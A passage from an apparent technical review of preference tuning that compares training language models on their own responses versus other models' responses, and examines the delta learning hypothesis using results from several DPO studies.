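DPO improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the agent's score rose from 47.6 to 51.5. Zhou and colleagues also tried online reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. Fifty updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 data-centre chips.

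They put the search cost of their own method at zero, but that figure covers only training. The model also searched the web while making the attempts it was trained on. Four pairs per task require at least four attempts, so the 21,000 pairs required at least 21,000 attempts. The online test spent $350 on searches for about 51,000 attempts, and at that rate the searches for the offline data would have cost at least $140. The offline method still saves money, particularly because the team can train on the saved attempts again, but it saves much less than the zero figure suggests.

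*OffSeeker* shows that training on one batch of a model's own responses can be useful, but not that it beats training on other data, because Zhou and colleagues didn't train the same agent on pairs from another model. In their results table, DPO raised OffSeeker's score on a Chinese web-search benchmark from 24.2 to 26.6, while reinforcement learning raised the score of WebSailor-V2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3 to 44.1. The two agents differ in size and training data, but the figures suggest that one offline round may not capture most of what online training can add.

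### Why a model's own responses might work better

The simplest argument for training on the model's own responses is that it corrects mistakes the model actually makes. In the train example, the model forgot the 10 spare minutes in one response out of four. Making that mistake half as likely would improve one answer in eight. In an UltraFeedback pair, the rejected response might instead come from Pythia-12B and repeat the question before going off topic. If the model being trained would do this only once in a million responses, users wouldn't notice if that probability were halved.

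Pan and colleagues describe the effect of a training step more exactly. At any point in training, the DPO formula predicts the probability that one response beats another. The step makes a response more likely if it wins more often in the data than predicted, and less likely if it wins less often. Judging the model's own samples is a direct way to find responses that it rates too highly.

However, the judge's selection is essential. Pan and colleagues also studied pairs in which the chosen response comes from a fixed set of good responses and the rejected one is a fresh, unselected sample from the model. They prove that when β is small, DPO on these pairs is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, lowering each response in proportion to how often the model gives it changes nothing on average. In their test on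 UltraFeedback, DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, and SFT on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. On a smaller dataset, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%.

The other argument concerns coverage, which is how well the sampled responses include the kinds that the ideal model would give. Suppose good answers to some type of question make up 1% of a model's responses. A round of training that raises this to 10% also gives the next round ten times as many good answers to learn from. Kim and colleagues prove a version of this. Leaving out constants and minor terms, a learner that samples only from the starting model needs at least

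$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

pairs in the worst case, while one that samples afresh in each round needs about

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

in total. $C$ measures how poorly the starting model covers the ideal one, $R$ is the greatest distance allowed between the two, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that the developer will accept. With $C$ = 10,000, $R$ = 5 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the formulas give 1,000,000 pairs and about 39,000. In the first formula, poor coverage multiplies the cost of precision. In the second, the developer pays for poor coverage once per round, and only a few rounds are necessary.

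The proof behind these numbers assumes that a fixed list of features describes every response, that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that the judge has the right preferences, so the numbers aren't predictions for a real model. Each round also needs a batch size of roughly $C$ or more, so splitting a small dataset into many tiny rounds may gain nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest using more samples in the early rounds, when coverage is poor, and in the last one, when precision matters.

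The theorem supports resampling as the model improves, but it does not show that a model's own responses are more useful for training than a better model's. If another model wrote the fixed dataset, $C$ depends on how well that model covers the ideal one, and it may do so much better than the starting model does.

In a related result about fixed data, Pan and colleagues show that if a good response never appears in the data, a DPO training step leaves its probability unchanged (Theorem 4.1). This assumes that the probability of each response changes independently. In a real model, responses share parameters, so training on some responses also affects others. Without this effect, DPO would be almost useless, since nearly every response a model gives after training is absent from the data. The theorem still supports the weaker claim that DPO has no direct evidence about kinds of response missing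 from the data, and that any change it makes to them is a side effect.

### What a model can't find by sampling

A model's own samples can't include anything that it never writes. If a program marks each response right or wrong, a prompt produces a pair only when the model gets it right at least once and wrong at least once. If the model is right with probability $p$ and answers $k$ times, the chance of this is

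$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

| How often the model is right | Prompts that give a pair, 4 samples | Prompts that give a pair, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 87.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 81.5% |

In practice, improving coverage can mean raising the success rate from 1% to 10%, which turns an almost useless set of prompts into a reasonable one when each prompt gets four samples. But the model must already succeed sometimes. At a success rate of 0.1%, even 16 samples per prompt leave more than 98% of the prompts without a pair. The last row shows that prompts also yield fewer pairs as the model gets better at them, so later rounds may need harder ones.

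A judge that scores on a scale can produce a pair for nearly every prompt, but the problem remains and is harder to notice. If all four responses to the train question were wrong, the judge would still pick the least bad one as the preferred response.

In *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025), sampling more varied responses from the model itself did not improve training, but mixing in responses from other models did. Li and Khashabi trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the best and worst of four of its own responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 to get more variety changed the length-controlled win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking the model for a different kind of answer each time lowered it to 21.4%. The average reward-model score of the responses also fell, and most of those Li and Khashabi read were varied but poor. Training on half the model's own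 pairs and half UltraFeedback's gave 29.4%, and the responses from other models added variety without the same loss of quality.

### What happened when researchers compared the sources

By early 2024, some researchers had reported that a model needs to sample new responses during preference tuning, while others had reported that fixed data was enough. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the disagreement by running experiments on simple choice problems, artificial language tasks and two real preference datasets. They found that methods that sampled from the model, or that lowered the probability of bad responses as DPO does, generally did better than methods that only imitated good responses from a fixed set. Doing both could help further. The sampling methods used no extra human labels, because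 a reward model trained on the original preferences scored the new responses.

Tajwar and colleagues found on-policy sampling most useful when the starting model seldom gave the best responses. If it already gave them often, imitation could be enough. A model that gives a good response 1% of the time can find it by sampling and give it more often in the next round, although sampling cannot find a response that the model never gives.

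Later experiments used full-size chat models. While developing Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI found that preference data that included responses from its own SFT model gave a better average benchmark score than data with responses only from other models. This result supports adding a model's own responses to the data, but it doesn't show that they should replace responses from other models.

Sun and colleagues directly tested replacing UltraFeedback's responses with the model's own. They trained three models for two rounds each, using one set of responses or the other in each round. Both datasets used the same prompts, and a small judge model called PairRM labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

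| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then UltraFeedback | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

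Llama did best when trained on its own responses in both rounds. Meta had already tuned this model heavily, so its responses were probably better than many in UltraFeedback, which came from models released by 2023. Zephyr did best when trained on UltraFeedback first and its own responses second, scoring 14 points higher than when it trained on its own responses in both rounds. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, did slightly better with UltraFeedback in every comparison, but none of the data helped it much.

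Sun and colleagues explain this pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, a weak model hasn't learned what good responses look like, and varied examples help it most. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model can find good responses on its own, and their quality matters more than their variety. Zephyr moved from the first stage to the second during its first round of training on UltraFeedback.

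To check this, they trained Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama 3 8B Instruct. These responses were better on average than UltraFeedback's but less varied, and they were off-policy for Zephyr.

| Data for the round | Gain from the SFT model | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama's responses | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr's own responses | +5.6 | +12.5 |

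In the first column, Llama's responses helped much less than UltraFeedback's even though they were better, so quality alone can't explain the difference. Variety is a plausible reason, although the two datasets also differ in other ways. In the second column, Llama's responses gave about two-thirds of the gain that Zephyr's own did. Much of the apparent benefit of on-policy data in that round could therefore come from using better responses than UltraFeedback's, whichever model wrote them. Without the correction for length, the model trained on Llama's responses did just as well as the one trained on Zephyr's own, with win rates of 37.0% and 36.9%.

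Sun and colleagues propose a test to predict which data will work better. For each prompt, the judge compares each of two responses from the model with each of two from the existing dataset. They recommend training on the dataset if its responses win more than half of these comparisons, and on the model's own responses otherwise.

Llama's responses won 62% of the comparisons before training and more after each kind of first round, so the test correctly predicted that its own responses would be the better training data. Phi-2's responses never won more than 25%, and the test correctly predicted that UltraFeedback would be better. It also predicted the better data for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia-6.9B at every starting point. The test was wrong in only one of 15 cases, Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's responses won 58% of the comparisons at that point, but a second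 round on UltraFeedback added 8.5 points, while a second round on its own responses added only 5.5. When the comparison was corrected for length, Zephyr's responses won only 46%, so the judge in the simpler test may have favoured them for being long.

The test doesn't require the theory of stages. It means training on whichever responses the judge rates higher, and it doesn't measure variety. The result also depends on the judge and the dataset, so a model that passes against old responses can fail against new ones. The success rate is less impressive than it sounds because the 15 cases involve only five models, and one of them, Pythia, never reached a length-controlled win rate of 3%.

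Li and Khashabi tested whether the benefit of training on a model's own responses depends on the task. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on equal numbers of preference pairs, either from UltraFeedback or from the model itself, and labeled both sets with the same reward model. They then sorted the AlpacaEval 2 prompts by type. Training the Llama model on its own responses gave a length-controlled win rate 5.7 points higher than training it on UltraFeedback for mathematics and 7.0 points higher for coding, but 2.9 points lower for creative writing and 3.3 points lower for personal recommendations.

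A plausible reason is that a coding problem has recognisably right and wrong answers, and the model produces some of each. There are many good ways to write a story, and the model's own attempts may all be similar. But AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so each category is small and the differences of about 3 points could easily be noise. And because a judge model scored the mathematics answers, a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean that more of them were correct.

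Across all prompts, the two sources performed about equally well, and a half-and-half mixture beat both. The next table shows the results on UltraFeedback's prompts. The benchmark average covers seven tests of knowledge and common sense and one of following instructions exactly.

| Preference data | Tülu 3 SFT, win rate | Tülu 3 SFT, benchmark average | Llama 3.1, win rate | Llama 3.1, benchmark average |
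|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 59.7 | 24.4% | 60.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 60.0 | 27.9% | 61.7 |
| Own responses | 15.2% | 59.7 | 27.3% | 62.1 |
| Half of each | 20.6% | 61.1 | 29.4% | 63.1 |

The mixture also performed best on a second dataset, HelpSteer2. When Li and Khashabi varied the proportions on UltraFeedback, equal shares worked best for both models. Keeping only the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest reward scores before mixing improved the results further.

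These results are hard to reconcile with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that a very similar Llama model gained three times as much from its own responses. The studies used different versions of Llama, different judges and different training settings, and neither identifies the reason for the discrepancy. Li and Khashabi warn that they couldn't search all possible settings. The size of the on-policy advantage for any one model is therefore less certain than a single experiment would suggest.

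Pan and colleagues tested smaller shares, again with the Tülu 3 SFT model. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, they sampled eight responses from the model and kept the one with the highest reward score. If it scored higher than the dataset's chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the dataset's response became the rejected one. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected response. Only one response in each of these pairs is therefore the model's own. They repeated the test with better and worse chosen responses in the dataset.

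| Chosen responses in the dataset | Prompts with an own response | Length-controlled win rate | School mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5% | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4% | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2% | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8% | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7% | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4% | 79.6 | 56.2 |

When the chosen responses were good, changing a tenth of the pairs raised the win rate by 4.9 points and the mathematics score by 1.4, but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.9. When they were poor, the same change raised the win rate by only 1.9 points, from 25.8%. The true gain may be smaller, because the figures in the 25.8% row match those that Pan and colleagues report elsewhere for a dataset with even worse chosen responses. A dataset with the same average chosen score as the 10% and 20% mixtures reached 26.7%, and with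 that as the baseline the gain would be 1.0 point.

Pan and colleagues conclude that a model's own responses help when added to good data but don't compensate for bad data. This is slightly odd, since the pairing rule should help a poor dataset more, because the best of eight samples will beat a weak chosen response more often than a strong one. The rule may not have been applied as described. The main text mentions only *rejected* on-policy responses, and an appendix note says the chosen responses were the same at every share. In that case, the experiment shows that a few of the model's better responses make useful rejected examples when paired with even better responses.

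### Choosing a source

The evidence favours starting with other models' responses when the model being trained is weak or almost never succeeds at the task. Zephyr's results suggest then switching to the trained model's own responses. If the model already writes better responses than the dataset contains, its own responses are the better first choice, especially for mathematics and code, where a program can judge them. For open-ended writing, other models' responses are worth keeping for their variety. When neither source is clearly better, an equal mixture is a sensible default, although the evidence for it comes mainly from tests of two 8-billion-parameter models.

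A developer can check most of this before paying for a full batch. Two responses to each of 300 prompts are enough for a rough version of the comparison that Sun and colleagues propose, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points. The comparison should use the same judge that will label the training pairs and, given what happened with Zephyr, correct for length. If the task has checkable answers, sampling each prompt several times also shows how many prompts would give a pair. When only a few per cent do, SFT on worked solutions or preference pairs from a stronger model will usually be a cheaper way to get the first successes than sampling more responses per prompt.

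## Must the chosen response be better than what the model can already write?

Under the test that Sun and colleagues propose, developers train on whichever responses a judge rates higher. This assumes that better responses make better training data, which is true of SFT, where a model copies its examples. But DPO works on the difference between two responses, so a good model might still learn something from two mediocre ones. If so, developers could replace expensive writers and judges with small models, and could keep improving a model on tasks where nobody has better answers than its own.

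The evidence seems contradictory. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters far more than how much better they are than the rejected ones. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2025) improved a model by training it to prefer weak responses to even weaker ones. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2026) tried the cheapest version of that method on seven other models and found that it barely helped.

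### Better chosen responses or a wider gap?

Pan and colleagues tuned the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. They gathered five responses to each prompt from several sources, scored them with a reward model, and sorted them into tiers from best to worst. In one series of runs, they always took the chosen response from the best tier and varied only the rejected one. In another, they always took the rejected response from the worst tier and varied only the chosen one.

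On UltraFeedback's prompts, the win rate after DPO depended more on the quality of the chosen responses than on that of the rejected ones. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%. When the chosen responses came from the best tier, DPO raised it to 33.6% with rejected responses from the second-best tier and 36.5% with rejected responses from the worst. When the rejected responses came from the worst tier, DPO raised it to 25.8% with chosen responses from the second-worst tier and 36.5% with chosen responses from the best. The reward gap between chosen and rejected responses varied in both comparisons, but it can't account for the larger effect of the chosen responses. Pairs of best over second-worst and pairs of second-worst over worst had similar average gaps, 4.0 and 3.6 points on the reward model's scale, but gave win rates of 34.5% and 25.8%.

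In Pan and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, the win rate rose each time the rejected responses got worse, and so did the scores for general knowledge and for following exact instructions. The effect was small but probably real. They say that the quality of the rejected responses had no consistent effect, which is true of their results on Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, but not of those on UltraFeedback.

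They then built six datasets from UltraFeedback's original responses to separate the two factors more carefully. Some share the same chosen responses and differ only in the rejected ones.

| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
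| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The win rate follows the same order as the scores of the chosen responses. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 8.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 1.4 and 0.8. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from a wider gap, but the chosen responses improved in those comparisons too.

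These changes differed in size, so it is fairer to compare the gain in win rate per point of score. Raising the chosen score by one point was associated with a gain of 2.3 to 4.0 points in win rate, while widening the gap by one point with the same chosen responses was associated with a gain of 0.3 to 0.9 points.

Even the worst of the six datasets raised the win rate by almost 9 points. Pan and colleagues don't report how their reward model scores the starting model's own responses, so we can't tell from the table which datasets contain chosen responses better than the model could write. The experiment shows that better chosen responses help more, but not that they have to be better than the model's own.

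Training on weak pairs can also do harm. On Open Assistant 2, training a model to prefer the second-worst response to the worst raised its win rate from 12.7% to 15.2% but lowered its score for following exact instructions from 74.3 to 66.5. The gap between the two responses was also small, about 1 point, so either the weak responses or the small gap could be responsible.

### Which half of the pair moves the model?

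Pan and colleagues also rely on the theorem described earlier: with a small β, DPO is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses if the rejected ones are unselected samples from the model itself. A single training step shows where this comes from and when it stops being true. When DPO begins, the model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has the same weight. Apart from a constant, the step moves the model's parameters in the direction

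$$\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that increases the probability of response $y$ fastest. The left-hand term is the step SFT would take on the chosen responses, and DPO subtracts the step SFT would take on the rejected ones.

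In the theorem's case, the right-hand term averages to zero, and the whole training gradient becomes approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;\approx\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

This is SFT on the chosen responses with a weak pull towards the reference model, which has a weight of 0.05 at β = 0.1. A model trained this way can't be expected to write much better responses than the chosen ones.

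The approximation replaces the logistic function $\sigma(z)$ with $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$, where $z$ is the difference between the two responses' DPO scores. At $z = 1$ this gives 0.75 instead of 0.73, but at $z = 3$ it gives 1.25 instead of 0.95. The result is therefore most reliable early in training, before the scores have moved far apart.

If a weaker model writes the rejected responses, the right-hand term doesn't vanish, and the theorem no longer applies. If the model being trained instead writes the *chosen* responses and a weaker model writes the rejected ones, the left-hand term averages to zero at the start of training, so all of the initial signal comes from the rejected responses.

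Geng and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment, except that their models always picked the most probable token instead of sampling. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then trained it to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, so no chosen response was better than what the model already wrote. The model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs instead gave 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers gave 62.7. The 0.4-point gain could be noise on its own, but reversing the pairs moved the score in the opposite direction.

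### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues call the general idea the delta learning hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model can improve from pairs whose chosen responses are no better than its own, as long as the chosen and rejected responses differ in a useful way. This can work even when imitating the chosen responses would make the model worse.

The researchers' simplest test measures a response's quality by its number of bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings when a prompt asked for bold sections. They trained the model on about 16,000 examples with fixed numbers of headings.

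| Method | Headings in the training responses | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings reduced the number of headings the model wrote. DPO with the same responses chosen over ones with two headings increased it to 81. The last two rows show that DPO does not always add headings.

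The trained model was useless because it put nearly every word in bold. In the training pairs, the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. The model generalised this to using more headings, and nothing in the pairs limited it to three. The formula based on how often each response is chosen and rejected couldn't have predicted 81 headings, since no training response had anywhere near that many.

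For a more realistic test, the team removed responses by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B from UltraFeedback. The remaining responses all came from models that chatbot users rated lower than the Llama models to be trained. SFT on the chosen responses cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the pairs, starting from the original model, raised it to 64.5. The 3-billion-parameter Llama's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rose to 59.0 with DPO.

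The main experiment replaces the responses in a production dataset, the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 preference data. The institute had collected responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues kept only the prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote every chosen response, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote every rejected one. No judge scored the new responses. This saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o fees and about 94% of the computing needed to write the responses.

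The table compares the writers with the student model before and after DPO. The average covers 11 benchmarks.

| Model | Average | School maths | Harder maths | AlpacaEval 2 | Exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer: Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 66.2 | 41.6 | 7.2 | 44.2 |
| Writer: Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5 | 75.7 | 39.6 | 18.7 | 76.5 |
| Writer: Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 17.8 | 64.0 |
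| Student: Tülu 3 SFT 8B | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 | 71.3 |
| After Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 72.5 |
| After Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 24.9 | 75.0 |
| After Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 | 78.6 |
| After the Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 32.8 | 80.4 |

The best cheap dataset and the Tülu 3 data are effectively tied. Geng and colleagues kept the best run from several training settings and five random seeds, so the 0.4-point lead means little. The tie is still remarkable given how the cheap dataset was made.

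The chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B are not clearly "weak", because that model is slightly better than the student on average and twice as good at harder mathematics. The student's gain there could be ordinary learning from a better writer. The row for Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B is clearer evidence. The 1.5B model, which wrote the chosen responses, is 11.4 points behind the student on average and also behind on school maths, AlpacaEval and following exact instructions, yet the student improved on all three. However, it improved much less than it did with the better writers.

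### How wide must the gap be, and in which direction?

Geng and colleagues then made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The student's average rose with the gap between the two models' scores until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fits the same curve.

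They also grouped the datasets by which model wrote the chosen responses and took the best result for each. Responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than the student, gave smaller gains than the rest. Once the writer was about as good as the student, using a better one added little. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model beat SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one. However, the student had already been through SFT on strong responses, so it may have had little left to gain from more SFT.

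Two datasets made the student worse than it was before training. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and a model with 14 or 32 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. During training, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable. Geng and colleagues suggest that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour. This is plausible given the formula for a single DPO step, which adds an SFT step on the chosen responses and subtracts one on the rejected responses. Here, the subtracted step would have improved the student. If the chosen responses are only slightly better than the rejected ones, adding their step may not make up for that loss.

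Preferring the larger model's response is a crude substitute for using a judge, but it works fairly well when the models come from one family. GPT-4o's labels matched this size rule on 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. The student averaged 62.9 when retrained with GPT-4o's labels, compared with 63.4 with the size rule.

The rule fails for skills that don't improve with size. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, scored 57.6 on resisting prompts designed to get around its safety training, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which wrote the rejected ones, scored 71.1. Training on their pairs lowered the student's score from 90.1 to 74.7. The Tülu 3 data lowered it only to 79.1, and Geng and colleagues think the drop was larger with the Qwen pairs because the chosen responses came from the less resistant model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the student's score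 also fell, to 82.0, with the Llama pairs, where the larger writer was the more resistant one. The prompts, which all these datasets share, may be partly responsible.

### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where each classifier is a high-dimensional vector. One vector classifies everything correctly, and the accuracy of any other depends only on its angle to that one. A student classifier learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher to those of a worse one. On average, each training step moves the student in the direction of the better teacher's vector minus the worse teacher's.

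Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. If every arrow has length 1, their components in the correct direction are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. Subtracting the weaker teacher's arrow from the stronger teacher's leaves 0.28 in the correct direction, even though both teachers are less accurate than the student.

The subtraction also leaves a mixture of the teachers' mistakes, which does little damage as long as it doesn't reinforce the student's own mistakes. This rarely happens, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies can improve the student.

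The improvement may be tiny. If all three models' mistakes are at right angles to each other, the student in this example can reach at most 80.2%, and training for about twice as long as it takes to reach that peak brings it back to 80%. But if the two teachers make the same kind of mistakes, most of those mistakes cancel out, and the student can reach about 87%. This could be a reason to take both teachers from one model family. The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO and a far simpler model, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.

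### The same idea in reasoning models

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the hypothesis on Nemotron 8B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, using 16,500 mathematics problems. In one dataset, DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote both solutions, and the team checked that the chosen one was right and the rejected one wrong. In the other, a small reasoning model called s1-7B wrote the chosen solutions and s1-3B the rejected ones, and nobody checked the answers. SFT on s1-7B's solutions made Nemotron worse, while SFT on DeepSeek-R1's made it better. DPO improved Nemotron by similar amounts with either dataset.

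Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the model that wrote the rejected solutions and used stronger models, up to one with 49 billion parameters, to write the chosen ones. Results in mathematics hardly changed, but science and coding scores rose steadily. A judge model rated how well each step of the reasoning followed from the last, and the average gap between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points on a five-point scale. Lee and colleagues credit the wider gap for the better scores. But since s1-3B wrote all the rejected solutions, the gap could widen only because the chosen solutions got better, so this design can't show which of the two raised the scores. Pan and colleagues used the same design in one of their tests and drew the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues.

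In another experiment, they tested whether the chosen answer has to be correct. Nemotron 4B wrote both the chosen and rejected solutions to 3,500 problems, and the team trained the student on each possible combination: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. Every combination raised the student's average in mathematics, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, and right over wrong raised it most.

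Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. This doesn't explain well why training on pairs that prefer wrong solutions to right ones helps, since there is no reason to expect better reasoning in the wrong solutions. When Geng and colleagues reversed their pairs, the model got worse. If training helps whichever response is preferred, the gain probably has little to do with the ranking, or the tests are too noisy to measure it. A run with random labels would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

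The team also selected pairs by the gap between the judge's ratings of the two solutions. The 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps did about as well as all 16,500. Differences in how well the steps followed from each other were the most reliable guide. Because the comparison was with the full set rather than 5,000 random pairs, it is stronger evidence that the full set was larger than necessary than that the selection was good.

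### What the same two writers give away

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models also gives away the label. Curci and colleagues work out by how much. Take a surface feature, such as a bulleted list, that appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected ones. Someone who sees only whether each response has a list tries to guess which response was chosen. If only one has a list, they pick that one. If both or neither have one, they toss a coin. Their accuracy is

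$$P(\text{only chosen}) + \tfrac12 P(\text{both or neither}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[P(\text{only chosen}) - P(\text{only rejected})\big]$$

Pairs in which both responses have a list add equally to $p_c$ and $p_r$, so the difference in the square brackets is just $p_c - p_r$. If lists are more common in the rejected responses, the guesser can pick the response without one. The accuracy is therefore

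$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

Suppose the chosen writer uses lists 80% of the time and the rejected writer 30%, independently. Only the chosen response has a list in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. In the other 38%, both have a list or neither does, so a guesser who picks the response with a list has to choose at random and is right half the time. Overall, the guesser is right in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs.

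The same formula applies to features that developers want a model to learn, such as correctness. Qwen 2.5 3B solves 77.7% of the school maths problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model solves 66.2%. Knowing which response is correct would therefore predict the label only about 56% of the time. In a dataset with both features, lists would predict the label much better than correct answers would, and DPO has no information about which of the two the developer cares about. The heading experiment shows how extreme such a habit can become.

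More data from the same two writers doesn't weaken the clue, because both shares stay the same. Balancing the shares over the whole dataset isn't enough either. If the chosen writer uses more lists than the other writer in recipes and fewer in mathematics, the overall shares may match, but a model that recognises the subject can still use the clue.

A varied pool of writers helps when the same writer is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. Suppose one writer uses lists 80% of the time and another 30%, and a judge prefers the first in 60% of pairs and the second in 40%. The average difference in list use between chosen and rejected responses is then 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the accuracy of guessing the chosen response from lists alone falls from 75% to 55%. Lists remain a partial clue if better writers really do use more of them.

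### Testing fixed pairs of writers on other models

Curci and colleagues started with the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, another model from the Allen Institute for AI. Several models had written its responses, and a judge model had ranked them. The team kept the prompts and had five fixed pairs of models write new responses, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. They then tuned the OLMo 2 1B SFT model on each version and measured the change in its average score on four benchmarks.

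| Writers | Pairs in which the chosen response is longer | Change in average |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool, ranked by a judge | 55% | +4.80 |
| Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.67 |
| Qwen 3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | −0.88 |

Together, the five fixed pairs changed the average by −0.14 points, which is a problem for both of the other views. Qwen 3 32B is far stronger than the student, so the chosen responses should have been good. It is also far stronger than Qwen 3 0.6B, so the gap between the chosen and rejected responses should have been wide.

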